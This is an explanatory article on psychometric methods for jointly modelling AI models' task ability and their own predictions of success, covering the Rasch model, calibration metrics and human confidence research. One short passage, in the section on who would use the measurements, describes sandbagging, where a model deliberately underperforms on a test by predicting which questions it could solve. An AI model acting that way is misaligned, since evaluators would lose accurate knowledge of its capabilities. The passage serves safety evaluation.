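# Jointly modelling AI capability and AI predictions of its own capability

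## What are the two things being measured, and what data does it take?

Researchers can score an AI language model on a set of tasks and also prompt it to predict how likely it is to solve each one. Joint modelling uses both the scores and the predictions to estimate a few hidden quantities in a single statistical fit. Two of them describe the model: its ability, written θ, which researchers infer from its scores, and its self-predicted ability, written φ, which they infer from its predictions. These two can differ a great deal. Difficulty, written b, describes the task. Most of the method comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, where test designers have long had to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the test.

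### Two tables of data

The data are two tables with the same rows and columns. Each row is a model and each column is a task, which psychometricians call an item. The first table contains the results, with 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. The second contains the models' self-predictions, written c. A self-prediction is either the chance of success the model stated for itself on that task or its yes/no answer to whether it could do it. In the invented example below, two models attempt the same four tasks.

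| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, self-prediction | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Model B, result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B, self-prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Public leaderboards publish many tables of results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of 102 models from one such leaderboard. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) assembles results for 6,544 model entries on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

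The second table usually requires a new round of queries, and existing tables of this kind are smaller. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) collected results and yes/no self-predictions from 20 models on six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 tasks each. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and, in a separate prompt, asked them to attempt it.

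The obvious summary, one average from each table, depends on both how the model rates itself and how hard the tasks are. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pair of averages for GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier OpenAI coding model, on 100 software engineering tasks. When reviewing finished work, the model put the chance of success at 73% on average, but the true rate was 35%. There are at least two possible explanations for this 38-point gap. The model may overrate itself, or the tasks may have been unusually hard and its estimates may not have fallen far enough to match. For example, a model that states 70% for every task would look underconfident by 20 points on a set where it solves 90% of the tasks and overconfident by 35 points on a set where it solves 35%.

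Chen, Yu and Huang (2026) object in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* that the usual practice lacks a model of item difficulty, which makes a discrepancy between confidence and accuracy hard to interpret. Good agreement is ambiguous too. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which questions they could answer, and noted that such a model might only be learning how hard a question is in general. The individual cells help because, unlike the averages, they show how other models did on the same tasks. If most of them failed, the tasks were probably hard, but if models of similar standing succeeded, self-overrating becomes the more likely explanation.

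### What a self-prediction predicts

The timing of the question changes what the number means. Kadavath and colleagues introduced two quantities that later work still uses. P(IK), the probability that "I know", is the chance that a model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. P(True) is the chance that one specific answer, already on the page, is correct. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the same distinction as two conditional probabilities:

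before the attempt: P(correct | prompt)

after the attempt: P(correct | prompt, reasoning, answer)

If a model solves a task in six out of ten attempts, its ideal estimate before each attempt is 0.6. After an attempt, the ideal estimate is close to 1 if the answer was good and close to 0 if it was bad. Asking before the attempt is better for estimating self-predicted ability, because the ideal estimate then depends only on the model and the task, which are what ability and difficulty describe. The ideal estimate after an attempt also depends on how that attempt went.

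Some studies collect estimates both before and after the model answers. The protocol in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) records an estimate, then an answer, then a second estimate made with the answer in view. Evidence on which estimate is more accurate is mixed. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimates made after answering were usually better, by a generally modest margin that was largest in mathematics. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite tendency on software tasks. For all three models, estimates made before any code was written separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch did, though no single difference was statistically significant. They suggest this is because a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer.

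When asked whether they could solve a task, reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they reply, can solve it first and then answer. Moran and Whiting traced an apparent success at self-prediction in mathematics to this. Barkan and colleagues prevented it in their single-step experiments by setting the reasoning budget to zero, but this meant testing those models in a mode that few people would choose for hard work. Kaddour and colleagues instead let the model read the code repository but blocked it from running or changing anything.

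The answer format also matters. A yes/no answer predicts whether the chance of success exceeds some cut-off, but each model has its own cut-off, which is unknown. Two models that estimate the same chance of success can therefore answer differently. Moran and Whiting still used yes/no answers because they wanted to compare models and expected those from different providers to use graded scales differently.

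A stated percentage is often less informative than it looks. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that each model's three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies, and that models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. For every model compared, a 0–20 scale produced more informative self-predictions than the standard 0–100 scale.

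Verbal categories let a model state its confidence without giving a number. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model its own answer and had it choose among ten ordered phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the probability range. They also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its answer token, the single symbol that names the option it chose. This second measure, which involves no statement by the model about itself, separated right from wrong answers better than the verbal rating did in their experiments. It requires a one-token answer and a provider that discloses the probabilities, and it does not carry over directly to models that reason before answering.

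Takayama and Shimizu use the probability that a model assigns to the *correct* option. Identifying that option requires the answer key, so this probability is a graded result, a finer version of 1 or 0, and belongs in the results table. The probability of the *chosen* option is available without the key and can serve as confidence.

### Ability, difficulty and item discrimination

Item response theory is the branch of psychometrics that models each single answer instead of the total score. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed in 1960. For a model of ability θ and a task of difficulty b,

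P(success) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Equivalently, the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), equal θ − b. Ability θ and difficulty b are therefore on the same scale, and the probability of success depends only on the difference between them. If θ = 1 and b = 0, the odds of success are 2.718 to 1, so the probability is 2.718/3.718 = 0.731. The same model has a probability of 0.5 on a task with b = 1 and 0.269 on a task with b = 2.

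The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds an item discrimination a for each task:

P(success) = exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

Item discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. At ability θ = 1 and difficulty b = 0, the chance of success is 0.881 on a task with discrimination a = 2 and 0.622 on a task with a = 0.5. In the MMLU data of Takayama and Shimizu, the questions on high school government and politics had a mean discrimination of 1.93, compared with 0.16 for high school mathematics, where the stronger models in the sample did hardly better than the weaker ones. (Their formula also multiplies a by the conventional constant 1.702.) Hofmann and colleagues found that many tasks with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

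We can't observe θ or b directly, and estimating either seems to require knowing the other. The usual method is to alternate between them, starting with the same difficulty for every task. With the difficulties fixed, we find the ability that makes each model's row of results most probable. Under the Rasch model, this is the value at which the expected number of solved tasks equals the actual number. We then fix the abilities and estimate each task's difficulty from its column in the same way, so that the expected number of models solving the task equals the actual number. Next, we shift the whole scale so that the average ability is zero, which changes no probabilities because every θ and b moves by the same amount. We repeat these steps until the estimates stop changing. Takayama and Shimizu use this method for the 2PL, updating discrimination along with difficulty, but they caution that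 the estimates it settles on for the 2PL may not be the best overall.

*Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach joint maximum likelihood and notes that if the number of tasks stays fixed while the number of test-takers grows, the estimates of the task parameters do not converge on the true values. The problem fades when both numbers are large. The more common alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, treats abilities as draws from a population and estimates that population's distribution. The plain alternating method has no finite ability estimate for a model that solves every task, because a higher θ always fits its row better. In practice, researchers add a mild penalty or a prior distribution to keep such estimates finite.

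The precision of the estimates depends on how many models and tasks the data include. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the task parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, and the error in ability shrank with the square root of the number of tasks. Language model data are lopsided, with few models and many tasks. Data from twenty models on 1,000 tasks can place each model fairly precisely while leaving each task's difficulty vague. Running the same model again reduces noise but does not add another respondent. Twenty models may also amount to fewer than twenty independent respondents, because many are closely related.

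Under the Rasch model, ability and average accuracy rank models identically as long as every model attempts the same tasks, but their scales differ. On tasks of difficulty b = 0, raising ability θ from 0 to 1 raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 2 to 3 raises accuracy only from 88% to 95%. When models attempt different tasks, the two measures can also rank them differently. A model that solves 60% of tasks at b = 2 has an ability of about 2.41, higher than the roughly 1.39 of a model that solves 80% of tasks at b = 0.

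Under the 2PL, models with the same accuracy on the same tasks can have different ability estimates, because a success on a highly discriminating task counts for more. Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against the average probability that models gave the correct option on the government and politics questions. Models with similar averages fell on separate curved bands, the upper one made up mostly of relatives of the Mistral models. When they weighted each question by its discrimination, the bands nearly merged, as the estimating equation implies. If models attempt the same tasks and the task parameters are known, only the discrimination of the solved tasks affects how their ability estimates differ. Hofmann and colleagues' statement that solving an easy task affects an ability estimate differently from solving a hard one is therefore not quite right in that case. Difficulty does matter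 when models attempt different tasks, as in the adaptive testing that Hofmann and colleagues propose.

### The simple metrics

Most published work on self-prediction relies on four metrics rather than θ or b. Each metric uses one model's row from both tables. Let y be the result on a task, c the self-prediction, and N the number of tasks.

Mean overconfidence = average of c − average of y

In the invented example, Model A's self-predictions average 0.75 and it solved half of its tasks, so its mean overconfidence is 0.25. Model B's mean overconfidence is zero.

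Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the tasks into bins by self-prediction and compares the two averages within each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × | average y in bin − average c in bin |

ECE detects when a model is too confident at the top of its range and not confident enough at the bottom, errors that would cancel out in mean overconfidence. The result depends on the bins. Model A's ECE is 0.25 with two bins of equal width and 0.45 with ten. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen of equal width. Dai and Wang point out that when replies cluster on two or three values, most bins are nearly empty, which makes the estimate unreliable.

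The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower scores are better. The scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that a model gets the best expected score only by stating its true chance of success. Model A scores 0.275 and Model B scores 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, looks only at order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher self-prediction than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half:

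AUROC = P(c on a solved task > c on a failed task) + ½ P(tie)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. Model A has four such pairs and orders three of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Model B gives every task the same number, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Model B therefore scores better on three of the four metrics, even though its self-predictions don't help decide which tasks to give it. They are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated chances match how often the model succeeds. Among tasks where it states 50%, it solves 50%. But they have no resolution, which is how well self-predictions separate the tasks a model solves from those it fails. Finlay and colleagues warn of this case, noting that a model can score well on ECE by always stating its average accuracy. The Brier score combines the two properties, since it equals a calibration error, minus a resolution term, plus a constant that depends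 only on the overall success rate.

The name for resolution varies between papers, which can mislead readers. Moran and Whiting call it "calibration", and many papers call it "discrimination", which already means a property of tasks in item response theory.

Calibration is the easier of the two to fix. Subtracting 0.25 from each of Model A's self-predictions removes its average overconfidence and lowers its Brier score to 0.2125, but the AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order has not changed. Kaddour and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to hunt for bugs when reviewing lowered its ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, while passing its original estimates through a fitted curve lowered it to 0.01. For this model, the bug-hunting prompt added no resolution that would justify its extra cost. All four metrics can also shift when the mix of task difficulties changes, which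 is another reason to include difficulty in the model.

### Who would use the two measurements

Some companies and developers route each task to one of several models, so they need to know which model is most likely to solve it. Estimates of each model's ability and each task's difficulty address this directly. A model's predictions of its own success help only if they contain information specific to that model, and Moran and Whiting doubt that they do.

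Rules for when a model should decline a task, or pass its work to a person, depend on the chances of success that the model states. A rule to send everything below 60% to a human reviewer works badly if the model rarely states less than 90%. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances, but those chances were too high, so the models accepted contracts they should have refused. The stakes are higher in medicine. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical system that should report when a case exceeds its abilities and refer the patient's file to a clinician.

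Safety evaluators instead want to know whether a model's reports about itself can be trusted, and what an accurate self-assessment would let the model do. Barkan and colleagues give the example of sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, the model must accurately predict which questions it could solve. An overconfident model would undershoot by a margin that evaluators could probably detect.

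## How have ability and confidence been modelled together in people?

Test designers and psychologists have often recorded more than whether people's answers are right or wrong. On computerised tests, they usually also record the time each answer took. In studies of metacognition (people's knowledge of their own thinking), they also record a confidence rating. The dominant framework in educational testing for modelling correctness together with a second measure was developed for response times. Most of it also applies to confidence, but one of its assumptions is much harder to defend in that case.

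### Accuracy and response time

The time a person takes over a task depends on how fast they work and on how much work the task involves, just as their result depends on ability and difficulty. For this reason, van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, proposed a separate measurement model for each kind of data. In a simple version, results follow the Rasch model and response times follow a matching equation:

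log(response time) = ξ − τ + noise

Here τ is the person's speed and ξ is the task's time intensity, the amount of time it requires. If ξ = 4.09, a person with τ = 0 typically needs 60 seconds and a person with τ = 0.5 needs about 36.

A second level joins the two models through one distribution over persons, which describes how ability and speed vary together, and one over tasks, which describes how difficulty and time intensity vary together. These distributions let us use response times when estimating ability, and answers when estimating speed. For example, if ability and speed correlate at 0.5 across persons, someone who works one standard deviation faster than average has an expected ability half a standard deviation above average before we see any of their answers. This initial estimate matters less as answers accumulate. Similarly, if hard tasks tend to take longer, response times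 help to estimate the difficulty of a task that few people have attempted.

Earlier researchers had often put response time into the equation for accuracy, or ability into the equation for time. Van der Linden objected that this confuses different levels. Within one person, speed and accuracy trade off, because hurrying leads to more mistakes. Across persons the correlation can still be positive, because able people may be both faster and more accurate. As long as each person keeps a steady pace, the model needs only one free speed parameter and one free ability parameter per person, and the correlation between them belongs in the distribution over persons. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can also replace either measurement model without rebuilding the rest, which van der Linden calls a "plug-and-play approach".

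The scales still need a zero point and a unit. Bolsinova and Molenaar (2018), in *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy*, set the average ability and the average speed to zero and the variance of ability to one. They did not need to fix the variance of speed, because response times are already measured in seconds.

### Conditional independence and its failures

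The framework attributes the whole relationship between the two records to the person's ability and speed and the task's properties. Once these are known, the probabilities simply multiply:

P(result, time | θ, τ) = P(result | θ) × P(time | τ)

This assumption is called conditional independence. Fast workers may well be more accurate overall, but under it, when one person takes unusually long over one task, the delay doesn't help predict whether that answer is right.

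In practice, response time and accuracy often remain related even after accounting for a person's overall speed and ability. Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues (2017) describe several reasons in *Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy*. A person who becomes more cautious halfway through a test slows down and gets more answers right, while a person whose concentration lapses slows down and gets more wrong. A task can also be harder for one person than for others of the same ability, perhaps because they studied a different curriculum, and they will tend to be slower and less accurate on it. People also use different methods. For example, one person may work out 1400 − 797 in their head while another does it on paper, with a different speed and error rate.

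Results and times alone often can't separate these explanations. If someone does unexpectedly badly on a task, a momentary drop in their ability explains the data exactly as well as the task being unusually hard for them. Bolsinova and colleagues therefore recommend collecting further evidence, such as pupil dilation as a sign of concentration, or the type of school a student attended.

Statisticians have also relaxed the assumption directly. The simplest change allows the unexplained part of the result to correlate with the unexplained part of the response time, separately for each task. Bolsinova and Molenaar describe an equivalent version that adds a term to the equation for accuracy:

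P(success) = Φ(αθ + β₀ + β₁z)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve and plays the same role as the logistic curve in the Rasch model. The number z measures how much slower than expected the answer was, in standard deviations. If β₁ is positive, slow answers are right more often than ability alone would predict. Their own extension adds a z² term. Very fast answers may be guesses and very slow ones may come from a poor method, so answers at a normal pace may be right most often. A model with only a linear term could then estimate an effect near zero and miss both patterns. In the educational test they analysed, the dependence on z was nonlinear for most questions. Other extensions drop the assumption that a person works at a steady pace. One by Fox and Marianti, discussed in *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (2024), lets a person's speed change during the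 test.

Conditional independence is a stronger assumption for confidence than for response time. It implies that, on tasks of equal difficulty, a person is no more likely to be right when they feel sure of an answer than when they feel unsure. This may be roughly true of predictions made before an attempt, but it is hard to believe of ratings made after an answer, since people give those ratings to distinguish their good answers from their bad ones.

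### Confidence as a noisy report of the chance of success

The closest existing template for a joint model of ability and confidence comes from two psychologists at Senshu University in Japan. Somatori and Kunisato (2022), in *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, start from the Rasch model, which gives each person a chance of success P on each task. They then assume that a perfectly rational person would report 100P on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people deviate from this in two ways, by a constant personal bias and by random scatter:

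confidence ~ Normal(100P + bias, 1/m), truncated to the range 0–100

m ~ Normal(μ, σ) across persons

The standard deviation of the scatter is 1/m, so m is the precision of a person's confidence. Somatori and Kunisato use m to measure metacognitive ability. If someone's chance of success, P, is 0.731 and their bias is +10 points, their ratings centre on about 83. With m = 0.1, the ratings scatter around that centre with a standard deviation of 10 points. With m = 0.01, the standard deviation is 100 points, and the ratings have almost no visible relation to P.

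The last line of the model pools information across people by drawing each person's precision from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An estimate of precision that rests on few or erratic ratings therefore moves towards the group average. The model pools only precision in this way. A full version of van der Linden's second level would also estimate how ability, bias and precision vary together in the population, which this model does not do.

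The model also has no separate self-predicted ability or perceived difficulty. Each person's confidence follows the true P, shifted by the same number of points on every task. A gap between self-predicted and true ability, φ − θ, would instead shift the predicted chance of success a lot on tasks near the person's level and very little on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for them.

Before using real data, the researchers simulated 100 people with known parameters and checked whether the fitted model recovered those parameters. True and estimated values correlated at 0.985 for precision but only 0.583 for bias, so the estimates captured about a third of the variation in the true biases. Truncation is a likely reason. The simulated difficulties had a standard deviation of 5, so P was often close to 0 or 1. When P is close to 1, a positive bias moves the centre of the distribution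 past 100, where the size of the bias has little effect on the ratings. The correlation for precision may overstate how well the model would recover precision in real people. The simulation drew m from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, and more than half of the positive values in that distribution correspond to a scatter of less than 1.5 points, which is more consistent than most real people are.

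Truncation also makes bias harder to interpret. A person with a bias parameter of zero, a scatter of 30 points and a 90% chance of success would give an average rating of about 72, because no rating can exceed 100. A simple comparison of confidence with accuracy would make this person look underconfident by 18 points.

In the first experiment, 78 students answered general knowledge questions and took a picture recognition test, both with four options per question. After each answer they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They also decided whether to submit the answer for points, but the model did not use these decisions. The second experiment included 58 participants, after the researchers excluded eight others who scored below chance. They took a word recognition test and did a task in which they learned by trial and error which of two stimuli usually brought a reward. The better choice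 switched after 40 trials.

The Rasch model does not suit this learning task, because each trial depends on the ones before. Somatori and Kunisato replaced it with a Q-learning model, in which a person keeps a value for each option and updates it after feedback. Confidence then depended on the difference between the two values, the previous confidence rating and a personal bias, again with scatter 1/m. Recovery of bias improved to 0.890. The simulated biases lay around 50, the middle of the scale, which is consistent with truncation having caused the weaker recovery in the first version.

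| | Precision and accuracy | Precision across the two tasks | Meta-d′/d′ and accuracy | Meta-d′/d′ across the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: general knowledge, picture recognition | −0.060, 0.148 | 0.399 | not compared | not compared |
| Experiment 2: word recognition, learning | −0.030, 0.063 | 0.368 | −0.400, 0.300 | 0.130 |

The researchers hoped that precision would be unrelated to accuracy, since otherwise it might just measure ability, and that it would correlate between tasks. Somatori and Kunisato's results fit both expectations. They compared precision with meta-d′/d′, a standard ratio from signal detection theory that aims to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers after allowing for accuracy. This ratio correlated with accuracy in both tasks and hardly at all between them. The comparison was not quite fair, because the meta-d′ method needs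 counts for each level of confidence, and a scale with 101 levels leaves most of those counts at zero. Somatori and Kunisato acknowledge that this may have spoiled the fit, and note that other researchers had grouped the same kind of scale into tens.

People's habits in using a rating scale could also explain the correlation between tasks. Someone who always gives similar numbers will do so in both tasks, whether or not they know anything about their own performance.

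The assumption of conditional independence causes a more basic problem. Someone who has a 50% chance on every question, and who rates 100 after each right answer and 0 after each wrong one, has perfect self-knowledge. But every rating lies 50 points from 100P, so the model assigns them low precision. It would assign the highest possible precision to someone with the same chance of success who rates 50 every time. This objection applies directly to the experiments, because participants gave their ratings after answering. It is much weaker for predictions made before the attempt.

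### Probability forecasts

In forecasting tournaments, participants state the probability of an event, such as an election result, and the organisers score the forecast once the outcome is known. They usually average each participant's Brier scores, but participants often answer different questions at different times. Someone who predicts next week's rain will usually look worse than an equally skilled forecaster who predicts tomorrow's.

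To adjust for this, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, applied item response theory to the forecasts themselves. They took the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that actually happened, so that a forecast of 0.9 for an event that did not occur counts as 0.1. A probit transformation then stretches these probabilities onto an unbounded scale, on which 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. On this scale,

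transformed forecast = easiness(t) + λθ + noise

where θ is the forecaster's ability, λ is how much ability matters for the question, and easiness changes with t, the number of days until the question resolves.

This model has no separate table of results. A high θ requires both knowledge of the world and the confidence to state extreme probabilities. The model can't separate the two, so it doesn't measure ability and self-predicted ability as two quantities.

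Merkle and colleagues used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They selected 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 two-outcome questions. They removed 30% of the forecasts at random, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing ones. The model accounted for 43% of the variation in the missing forecasts, compared with about 15% for a model that included only differences between questions and about 5% for one that included only differences between forecasters. All but one of the questions became easier as the resolution date approached.

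The new ranking of forecasters differed substantially from the old one. The rank correlation between ability and mean Brier score was −0.43, where −1 would be perfect agreement, because low Brier scores are good. Some of the difference came from timing. Two forecasters with very different Brier scores had similar ability estimates because one had made many of their bad forecasts long before the questions resolved. Question difficulty explains only part of the change, since standardising Brier scores within each question, which roughly corrects for difficulty, strengthened the correlation only to −0.59. Using each person's median Brier score, which largely ignores occasional large errors, strengthened it to −0.84. This suggests that the model changed the ranking mostly by penalising large errors less than the mean Brier score does. It gave higher ability estimates to people who made bold forecasts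 and were usually right than to cautious people with equally good Brier scores.

That leniency matters if forecasters know how they will be scored, because the ability estimate is not a proper score and a forecaster may gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. The estimate also only compares forecasters with each other, so the forecaster ranked best in a group may still forecast poorly.

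*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) removed the first problem by building the Brier score into the model. It rounded forecasts to six values and modelled the chance that a forecaster earns each possible score on a question, given the forecaster's expertise and the question's difficulty and discrimination. The estimate of expertise depends on a weighted sum of Brier scores, with more weight on more discriminating questions. As in the 2PL, difficulty by itself affects the ranking only when people answer different questions. They usually did in this tournament, because participants chose their questions and about two thirds of all possible forecasts were missing.

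The weighting matters most for surprising events. If nearly everyone fails to foresee something, good forecasters do about as badly as poor ones, so the question has low discrimination. The weighted sum then gives the miss almost no weight, while a plain average counts it in full. The model also fitted such events less well, with a poor fit for 13 of the 32 questions on which the status quo changed, compared with 7 of the 120 on which it held.

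Bo and colleagues tested their estimates on the "super forecasters", whom the organisers had picked for their low Brier scores. This group differed from the others by 2.09 standard deviations in estimated expertise, compared with 1.55 in Brier score. The expertise estimates had a much smaller advantage in predicting future performance. For 130 people who continued into a fourth year, earlier Brier scores accounted for 37% of the variation in new Brier scores, and the expertise estimates accounted for 39%. The ability estimates from the model of Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues accounted for 7%, no doubt partly because they favour bolder forecasting than the Brier score does. So when people answer many of the same questions, their average Brier score contains most of the useful information. The case for the item response model is stronger when data are sparse. In simulations by Bo and colleagues,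 true and estimated expertise still correlated at 0.85 when 80% of the forecasts were missing and which ones were missing depended on expertise.

### Distributions, noise and bias

Forecasters gave probabilities of exactly 0, 0.5 and 1 far more often than a smooth distribution would produce. Any statistical model of confidence has to account for these clusters and for the scale's bounds at 0 and 1.

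Models of confidence can use a truncated normal distribution, as the Senshu model does, or a beta distribution, which only takes values between 0 and 1. *Hierarchical models of simple mechanisms underlying confidence in decision making*, by Merkle, Smithson and Verkuilen, used the beta distribution for raw confidence ratings in a two-alternative experiment. This distribution can be hump-shaped, lopsided or U-shaped. If its mean is μ and its precision is ν, its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + ν). With μ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.12 when ν = 10 and 0.28 when ν = 1. Greater scatter does not pull the mean towards the middle, as it does in a truncated normal distribution. The study also found that simple theories of confidence that seemed adequate for data averaged over people had shortcomings when fitted to individual ratings.

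The beta distribution gives zero probability to any single value, including 0 and 1, so researchers who use it must shift ratings of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inwards or model them separately. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues instead reduced every forecast to one of five ordered categories: 0, between 0 and 0.5, 0.5, between 0.5 and 1, and 1. The resulting ability estimates still correlated at 0.87 with those from the full probabilities, so much of the detail in the forecasts was unnecessary for ranking people.

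The choice of distribution also involves a claim about where the noise comes from. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos, 2022) divides the formation of a confidence rating into stages. For example, a person decides which of two categories a faint stimulus belongs to, using internal evidence that is a noisy version of the stimulus. To judge their confidence, they read out the strength of that evidence, convert it into a probability of being right and report the result on a scale. Noise can enter at the readout, if the person misjudges the strength of the evidence, or at the reporting stage, if they have a clear sense of their confidence but translate it badly into a number.

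Bias can enter at the same two points, either as a constant shift or as a multiplication, which gives four bias parameters. Some have a natural interpretation. For example, a person who multiplies the evidence by more than one behaves as if they underestimated the noise in their own perception, and so becomes overconfident. In simulations, Guggenmos could recover any single bias across most levels of performance, but recovery could become unreliable when the model included more than two. Decisions and confidence ratings therefore support only a coarse account of where someone's overconfidence comes from, and the researcher has to choose which biases to include, either in advance or by comparing models.

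The simulations also show that the difference between average confidence and accuracy can be a misleading measure of metacognitive bias. Guggenmos simulated an observer with no metacognitive bias. When the stimulus was so faint that the observer performed at chance (50% correct), average confidence was 75%. The observer always picks the option that the noisy evidence favours, so confidence is never below 50% and often well above it. The apparent overconfidence shrank as the task became easier. The 75% figure depends on the observer not knowing that the stimulus is invisible, because an observer who knew would report 50% confidence.

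Censoring describes the ends of the confidence scale more naturally than truncation does. Guggenmos points out that truncation discards values outside the range, whereas a person who feels "more than certain" still gives a rating of 100. Under censoring, values beyond the end of the scale are recorded at the end, which would also explain some of the clusters of extreme ratings.

Two features limit how far this framework applies to test questions. First, the experimenter sets the strength of each stimulus, so difficulty is known on a physical scale, whereas general knowledge questions have no such scale. Second, Guggenmos fits the model in two stages, estimating perception from the decisions alone before modelling the confidence ratings. He does this because the theory of perception is better established, and errors in the theory of confidence could otherwise distort the estimates of perception.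 But it also means the confidence ratings can't improve those estimates, and that improvement is one of the main reasons to fit everything together.

### Choices instead of ratings

People can also reveal their self-predictions without a rating scale. When test-takers choose which of two questions counts towards their score, they show which one they expect to do better on, given the points at stake. Such choices usually cause a missing-data problem, because people leave out the answers they would probably have got wrong. *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests* (Culpepper and Balamuta, 2015) avoids this by having participants answer both questions before choosing one.

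In an experiment by Culpepper and Balamuta, 252 participants answered 30 questions and made 15 choices, each between a hard question and an easy one. The hard questions were worth 12 to 16 points and the easy ones 4 to 6, according to the researchers' software documentation, *Choice Item Response Theory* (2022). The joint model uses a two-parameter item response model for the answers. The probability of choosing the hard question depends on the points on offer, the two questions and personal tendencies that may vary with ability. Culpepper and Balamuta found that people tended to make choices that matched their ability, and that a choice provided about as much information about ability as an answer did. Choices could therefore make test scores more precise without any new questions.

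A person's choice of question is a limited measure of their confidence because it also reflects their attitude to risk. Suppose the hard question is worth 14 points, the easy one is worth 5, and only correct answers earn points. A person who is certain of the easy question and wants the highest expected score should choose the hard one if they think their chance of getting it right is above 5/14, or about 36%. A cautious person may still take the easy points. Varying the points helps because it shows how large the reward for the hard question must be before someone switches to it.

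General overconfidence can still go undetected. Someone who overestimates both chances by the same proportion makes the same choices as someone who judges both correctly, because the choices depend only on the ratio between the chances. The contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered to language models avoid this problem. Declining a contract guaranteed a payoff of zero, so the decision to accept or decline depended on the stated chance of success itself.

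## How could a joint model for AI systems be written and fitted?

A joint model for AI systems can be built from parts of psychologists' models of response time and confidence. The version below combines those parts and does not come from any single paper. It has one equation for each table of data and a distribution that links the two equations.

### The equations

For AI model i and task j, the results follow the Rasch model:

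log-odds of success = θ_i − b_j

The self-predictions follow a matching equation:

log-odds of c_ij = κ_i(φ_i − d_j) + noise

Ability θ and difficulty b mean the same as before. Perceived difficulty, d, is a task's difficulty as implied by the self-predictions. It may differ from b, for example if an easy task has a long, forbidding statement. Self-predicted ability, φ, is the perceived difficulty at which a model gives itself a 50% chance of success. The latent gap, φ − θ, measures how far the model overrates itself, in log-odds units.

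Sensitivity, κ, is how strongly a model's self-predictions change as tasks get harder. At κ = 1, each extra unit of perceived difficulty lowers the stated log-odds by one, just as each extra unit of difficulty lowers the true log-odds by one. At κ = 0.5, it lowers them by 0.5. If a model states about 70% for every task, κ is close to zero and φ becomes very large, because no realistic task would bring its self-prediction down to 50%. Takayama and Shimizu describe the same instability for tasks, whose estimated difficulty becomes unreliable when their discrimination is close to zero. The product κφ, which is the model's stated log-odds on a task of perceived difficulty zero, is safer to report in this case.

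The last part of the model describes how the two abilities vary together:

(θ_i, φ_i) ~ bivariate normal with correlation ρ

If ρ is close to 1, more capable models also rate themselves higher, while a value close to 0 means that self-ratings reveal little about how models rank in capability. The pairs (b_j, d_j) have the same kind of distribution, and their correlation shows whether models also expect the harder tasks to be harder.

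Fox, Klotzke and Simsek (2023), in *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times*, use the same structure for test-takers. Their response-time equation also multiplies the difference between a person parameter and a task parameter by a slope, but their slope varies by task, whereas here it varies by AI model because the aim is to learn how each model responds to difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu also fit two kinds of response from language models together, but both kinds measure performance and depend on a single ability, so their model has no φ.

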